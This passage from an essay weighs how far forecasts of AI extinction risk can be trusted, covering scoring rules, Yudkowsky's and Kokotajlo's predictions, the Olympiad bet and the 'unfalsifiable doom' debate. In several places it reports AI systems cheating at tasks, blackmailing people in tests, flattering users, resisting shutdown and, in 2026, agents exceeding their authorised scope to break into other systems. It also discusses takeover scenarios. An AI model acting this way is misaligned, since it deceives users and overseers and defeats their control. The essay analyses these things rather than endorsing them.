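- A reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.
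- Judgment. Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust a guess, and the guesses vary too much. In the 2022 tournament the top quarter of AI experts gave at least 12% for extinction, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave practically zero.

A good record on other questions is weak evidence of how well a forecaster handles very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is equally good except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anybody has made.

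They also think that the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a common scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. This last point is weaker, because a forecaster who can't decide between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average, even if no one is scoring the forecast.

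Their strongest argument is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and citing forecasters' estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. In the autumn of 2026 they republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they say that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse the forecasters of intending to mislead, and they aren't hostile to forecasting in general, as Narayanan's role advising the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows.

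One reply is that governments can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small, and people may find that assumption easier to challenge once it is written down. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, by a philosopher, makes the related argument that anyone who dismisses the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or be willing to ignore a risk that isn't, and that both are unreasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, because they object to the numbers and not to all precautions.

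How much the estimate matters depends on the cost of the policy. American agencies value preventing one expected death at $13 million. At that rate, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $1.7 trillion to the United States if the superforecasters' 0.38% were right, and about $13 trillion if the AI experts' 3% were. A $10 billion programme would be worth its cost even if the superforecasters' estimate were a hundred times too high. A halt to AI research that removed the same share of the risk but cost the country $5 trillion would be worth it on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. So a government needs to know which estimate is right mainly when a measure is expensive, and the estimates are too unreliable for that purpose.

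Low estimates are also easy to misuse. One reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimists presumably expect governments to restrain AI. Citing their optimism as a reason for governments not to restrain it would then be circular.

### Why the bias test is hardest on these forecasts

Many forecasts depend on judgments that wishes or interests could sway. They can still pass the bias test if results correct them. A few elections will show that a forecaster who always favours the party in power is unreliable, for example, but no similar record of results can correct forecasts of extinction.

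Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2050 a 10% chance, spread evenly over the years, another gives it 0.1%, and an outsider thinks they are equally likely to be right. A year without extinction should raise the outsider's confidence in the optimist from 50% to about 50.1%, and twenty such years would raise it to only about 52%. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to update. Either forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a whole career, for reasons unrelated to AI, without the results ever showing it.

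Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they become like religious arguments. This is a fair criticism of a probability given on its own, but less fair to the premises behind it, because experiments can test whether models cheat or resist shutdown. Even a clear result would leave most of the disagreement in place, as the institute's sceptics and worriers expected in 2023.

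Tetlock is involved in a project that tries to get around this. Harford explains that it uses AI forecasters to predict smaller disasters as well as enormous ones, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters. If a forecaster gave each of fifty such disasters a 10% chance and none happened, those forecasts would look too high, since they implied only about a 0.5% chance of that outcome. The project's forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Success with small disasters would be some reason to trust them on large ones. That inference works for asteroids because small and large impacts follow the same physics, but it may be weaker for AI, because a machine that deliberately took control might have little in common with earlier accidents.

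Outsiders often can't check the near-term evidence either. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones, this was the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among people who already feared AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR's access also depends on the company's goodwill. Readers therefore had to decide how far to trust the report, and their earlier opinions about AI risk probably influenced that decision.

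## Which predictions failed and which came true

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, but the people who make such forecasts have also predicted events only a few years away, and their record on those is some evidence about their judgment. Both sides have made many claims since the 1990s, so selective examples can make either look foolish. It is fairer to count only public statements, from forecasters and critics alike, that give a date and are clear enough for an opponent to mark right or wrong.

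This excludes some famous cases. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of language models, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. People often cite it as a failed prediction, but the title gives no date and doesn't explain what hitting a wall would look like. Forecasters on every side make this mistake. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage on the problem from *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. It calls forecasts without a time frame absurd and says forecasters routinely make them.

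### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's clearest failed prediction is that the Singularity would happen by 2025. He made it in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an email to a man who had noticed his date for the Singularity moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that the man could rely on that date. He gave several reasons for the earlier date, including that he had worked out how to build the machine himself on a cluster of ordinary computers and that he had cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by a factor of a thousand or more.

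Two other dates that critics might quote don't count as failed predictions, because one was a hope and the other a target. In *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he imagined his institute announcing a test of an AI in July 2007, but he called this his "hoped-for timeline". In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and said it was "not the most likely date". He chose 2010 because he thought it was probably the deadline for building one before somebody used nanotechnology to destroy the world.

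In a 1999 essay, written when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, three years before the date he attributed to Eric Drexler (quoted in Garfinkel 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*). He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001 he or his institute also estimated that the institute's final AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but called this only a guess that depended on funding.

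Garfinkel, a researcher at GovAI, concludes that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and some of his defenders think it unfair to bring up the work of a 20-year-old. Garfinkel answers that predictions about world-changing technology take decades to fail clearly, so people can score only the old ones. This seems right. Garfinkel later said that he should have either dropped his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

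The failed predictions were mostly the Extropian timetable. Yudkowsky made these mistakes before he argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, so they are better evidence about his judgment than about that argument. Still, a critic can reasonably be uneasy that he had already predicted that a different technology would arrive soon and destroy the world by default.

### The debate with Hanson

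In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind, a scenario known as "foom". The book collecting their posts also includes a live debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. There Yudkowsky said he tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team would find some deep insights, write a program clever enough to reprogram itself, and start an intelligence explosion. Earlier, when Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky had suggested that once the machine had nanotechnology, economic output could at least plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

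Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what Hanson called content, which today would mostly mean data. He expected many projects to improve by borrowing from one another, so none would get far ahead.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave a date, so nobody can strictly say who was right. But the last fifteen years fit Hanson's prediction better. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on computing and train their models on much of the internet, and several of them are within months of each other. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky's prediction will very probably turn out wrong and that Yudkowsky's reasons for it were weak. Two of those reasons were that the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte and that a fairly small change in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees.

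Yudkowsky has a partial defence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a world champion. Yudkowsky argued that this counted against Hanson, because one simple, general method had outdone years of accumulated human knowledge. Language models also use a general method, but they need an enormous amount of human writing to learn from. As Garfinkel says, Hanson didn't foresee them either.

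People who made early versions of the AI risk argument often assumed that one project would achieve a sudden takeoff. Many people who worry about AI have since dropped that assumption and expect a slower takeoff with several competitors.

### Whether machines would understand what people want

In his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. He used the story to argue that human values are too complicated to write down in a wish.

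In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 had weakened this lesson. A person could describe the explosion to GPT-4, ask whether it was what the son wanted, and get a sensible answer. Barnett concluded that people now had something close to a usable description of ordinary human values, although Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had treated producing one as a large part of the problem.

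Writers at MIRI replied that they had never predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. They could point to a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". They said the difficulty was making a machine act on human values, not just know about them. Barnett answered that they had misread him, and that he was talking about whether people could specify what they want in a form that a machine can use, not about what a machine would know.

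The old essays give no dates or measures for scoring their predictions, so neither side can claim a measured success. Barnett seems right that specifying values turned out to be easier than readers of those essays would have expected. But MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it has also held up, since a model can know what its user wants and still cheat, as o3 did.

### The Olympiad gold medal

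The best example of a fair test is a disagreement that both sides wrote down in advance. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a smoother takeoff, discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

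In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, enough for gold. Christiano had pointed out an ambiguity on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

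The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Yudkowsky's score is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706 and Christiano's (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846. The table also includes the participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who were asked much the same question, and a reader of Christiano's post who said 30%.

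| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score, since an AI won gold | Score if none had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

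Yudkowsky's forecast was better than those of Christiano and the two panels, but he too thought gold was unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have scored better than his. One question can't show much about who forecasts better. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had given the same two numbers on a hundred such questions, Yudkowsky would have had the better average score only if more than twelve of the events had happened. Christiano proposed giving Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two equally might now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. After readers objected, he agreed that this was too much, since neither of them had thought about the question for more than a few hours.

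Christiano did better on a harder question. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests, and he set a rule in advance for identifying that problem. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, which few of the students solved. But his rule picked problem 3 that year, because problem 3 was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra, and the system failed problem 3. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, and both gold-winning models failed it.

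He also said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He did not list a change in his probability of extinction.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI the following year, described chatbots that millions of people would talk to, models that reason in steps before they answer, and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Two events came sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy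 in 2022, not 2025. The flood of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

Alexander is not a neutral source, because he and Kokotajlo wrote the next scenario together. Selective memory is also a problem. If two hundred people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about two of them will get nine or ten right, and people will read those two afterwards and forget the rest. Kokotajlo's predictions were too specific for luck alone to explain their success, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and his essay is famous because its predictions did well.

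The remedy is to judge forecasters by the next forecast they make after becoming known for a good one. Kokotajlo's next one was "AI 2027", which he, Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In their story, AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI then kills almost everyone.

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but concrete ones are more useful for thinking things through. If a scenario contains fifteen independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 3.5%. So it makes more sense to grade the details separately than to ask whether the whole scenario came true.

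The people who wrote it did this themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the things they could measure went at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
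| Date when a company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

People who grade their own predictions want a good mark and have many choices about how to calculate it. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but the graders chose the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104% of the pace their model had implied, but 66% of the pace shown by the line they published, which contained an error. Readers had seen only the published line in April 2025, so a strict grader would use the 66%.

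The scenario's predictions scored worst on how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, took this to mean that the speedup had fallen far short. One of the graders replied that the score measured the pace of change and was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. The group gives a good excuse for the error, though it doesn't make the error smaller. When AI Futures Project published the scenario, METR had not yet released its trial, which found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

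*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% and used about 75%. Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions the group graded. They dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, but they also dropped predictions about computing power that had been mostly on pace, so it's hard to say whether the change raised or lowered the estimate overall. Their largest error was about how much the public thinks about AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better survey. They may well be right, though people look harder for faults in a measure when the results go against them.

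They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the story, China's government had brought its AI projects together by then, and the leading American company could keep out the best criminal hackers. Neither seems to have happened. The section on early 2026, about AI taking over programming, did very well.

Kokotajlo has also kept changing his forecast. His median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but a date that moves that far so quickly is still very uncertain.

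### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics about language models have a mixed record too. In early 2024 Marcus predicted that companies would release seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level that year, and that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint. That was close, since OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a blog post that marks many people's forecasts, includes his prediction that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in a bet he had made with Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. That prediction seems to have come true, although people could argue about several of the tasks.

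Yann LeCun said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-3.5 could answer such questions by the end of that year. The prediction had no deadline, but because he said "never", a single counterexample refutes it. LeCun could reply that the model learned only the wording and still doesn't understand tables, but he would then have to name a test that would show the difference. In 2023 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the present kind. The deadline for that is 2028, and judging by their makers' revenue, he will probably be wrong.

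Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored about 50%. They also underestimated scores on a broad test of knowledge, though by less. They overestimated progress on the one safety measure, which tested how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

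Forecasts from more recent panels have been both too high and too low. AI Futures Project reports that survey respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that the overshooting shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much.

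Enthusiasts made the worst predictions for 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single person by then. The researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during the year an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. Neither prediction was about danger, so people who fear AI are not the only ones who are overconfident about it.

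*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a LessWrong post by a writer who thinks "AI 2027" is far from accurate, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. Both predictions will be hard to judge. AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies, which some people may count as meaningful self-improvement, and people differ on what they find scary.

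### What a capability forecast can show

People who fear extinction from AI have on the whole predicted its abilities better than most sceptics. To see how much this should raise an outsider's estimate of the danger, suppose the outsider starts with three possible views of the future. In the first, AI improves slowly. In the second, it improves fast and this ends well. In the third, it improves fast and this ends badly.

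| View | Before | Chance it gave to an Olympiad gold by 2025 | After the gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress that ends in catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Fast progress that turns out well | 40% | 40% | 71% |
| Slow progress | 50% | 5% | 11% |

The chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 18%, because a machine has to be powerful before it can kill everyone, but the good outcome remains four times as likely. If fast progress continued to surprise people for years, the probability of the slow view would fall towards zero, but the chance of catastrophe would never pass 20%. Only evidence that is more likely under one of the first two views than the other can change this four-to-one ratio.

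Such evidence is hard to get from published forecasts. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the graders could score benchmarks and revenue precisely, but couldn't grade a claim that a model was aligned until something had gone badly wrong. The scenario did include one relevant prediction, that in late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The graders call this a potential counterexample, since users had partly provoked it. If it counts, the scenario was too optimistic on this point.

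### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argued that the book's central claim can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an obvious interest in the dispute, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

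The book says that training can't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want, and that a superintelligence with strange goals would kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett and colleagues criticize its chapter on this for using stories about aliens and an imaginary company, and almost no research on real models. They say that if the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, no result can count against it, though they don't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence.

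Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence in an online appendix, including Grok's outburst and models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered users or fed their delusions. They say this is what one would expect of machines with alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors answer that all of it is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use these systems every day without catching one plotting to kill everybody.

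Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness proves little, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody selected the colleague out of thousands of versions for seeming generous, and we know a lot about what people who bake cookies usually want. If a well-meaning model would sound friendly 99% of the time and a misaligned one 95% of the time, a friendly chat favours the well-meaning model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. Good behaviour when a model has real tools and believes that nobody is watching would be much better evidence.

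The two sides also disagree about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and his co-authors say that evolution could only adjust the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since someone who grows up where everybody thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too. Their criticism of the evolution analogy seems fair, but a child already has human instincts, so their own comparison assumes part of what is in dispute.

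The last disagreement is about whether people will get more than one chance to make AI safe. According to the book, engineers can test their methods only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work the first time on a machine that could. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason for a sharp line between the two. They say AI systems will pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. People would then have time to notice problems and fix them. They point out that this process has already made language models much more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

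Defenders of the book reply that fixing weak models was never the hard part. In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader added that an argument from premises is still an argument, and that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable. Another thought the dispute about alien drives was beside the point, because a person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster out of ordinary selfishness.

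Others answer that testability depends on which rival view is used for comparison. People who fear extinction made risky predictions, and were often right, compared with those who thought that powerful AI was a century away or would remain a passive tool. They made almost no risky predictions compared with someone who expects equally powerful AI agents and a good outcome. But if Barnett and his co-authors expect everything to look much the same until machines become powerful enough to take over, nobody can test their optimism before then either.

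The two views partly disagree about what happens before then. If problems yield to repeated fixing, serious misbehaviour should become rarer as models improve, or at least easier to contain. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company acted outside the scope that people had authorised, and some of them broke into other organisations' systems. That is worse than the optimists' theory would suggest. It also differs from what the book describes, because the agents were not trying to take over, and people found out and responded. Whether such incidents continue over the next few years should be evidence for one view or the other.

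A hard-to-test claim can still be true, but it is a mistake to be very confident in one. Garfinkel reports that in 2022 Yudkowsky publicly held that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. That view needs much stronger evidence than an estimate of 5% does, and so does a critic's estimate of zero.
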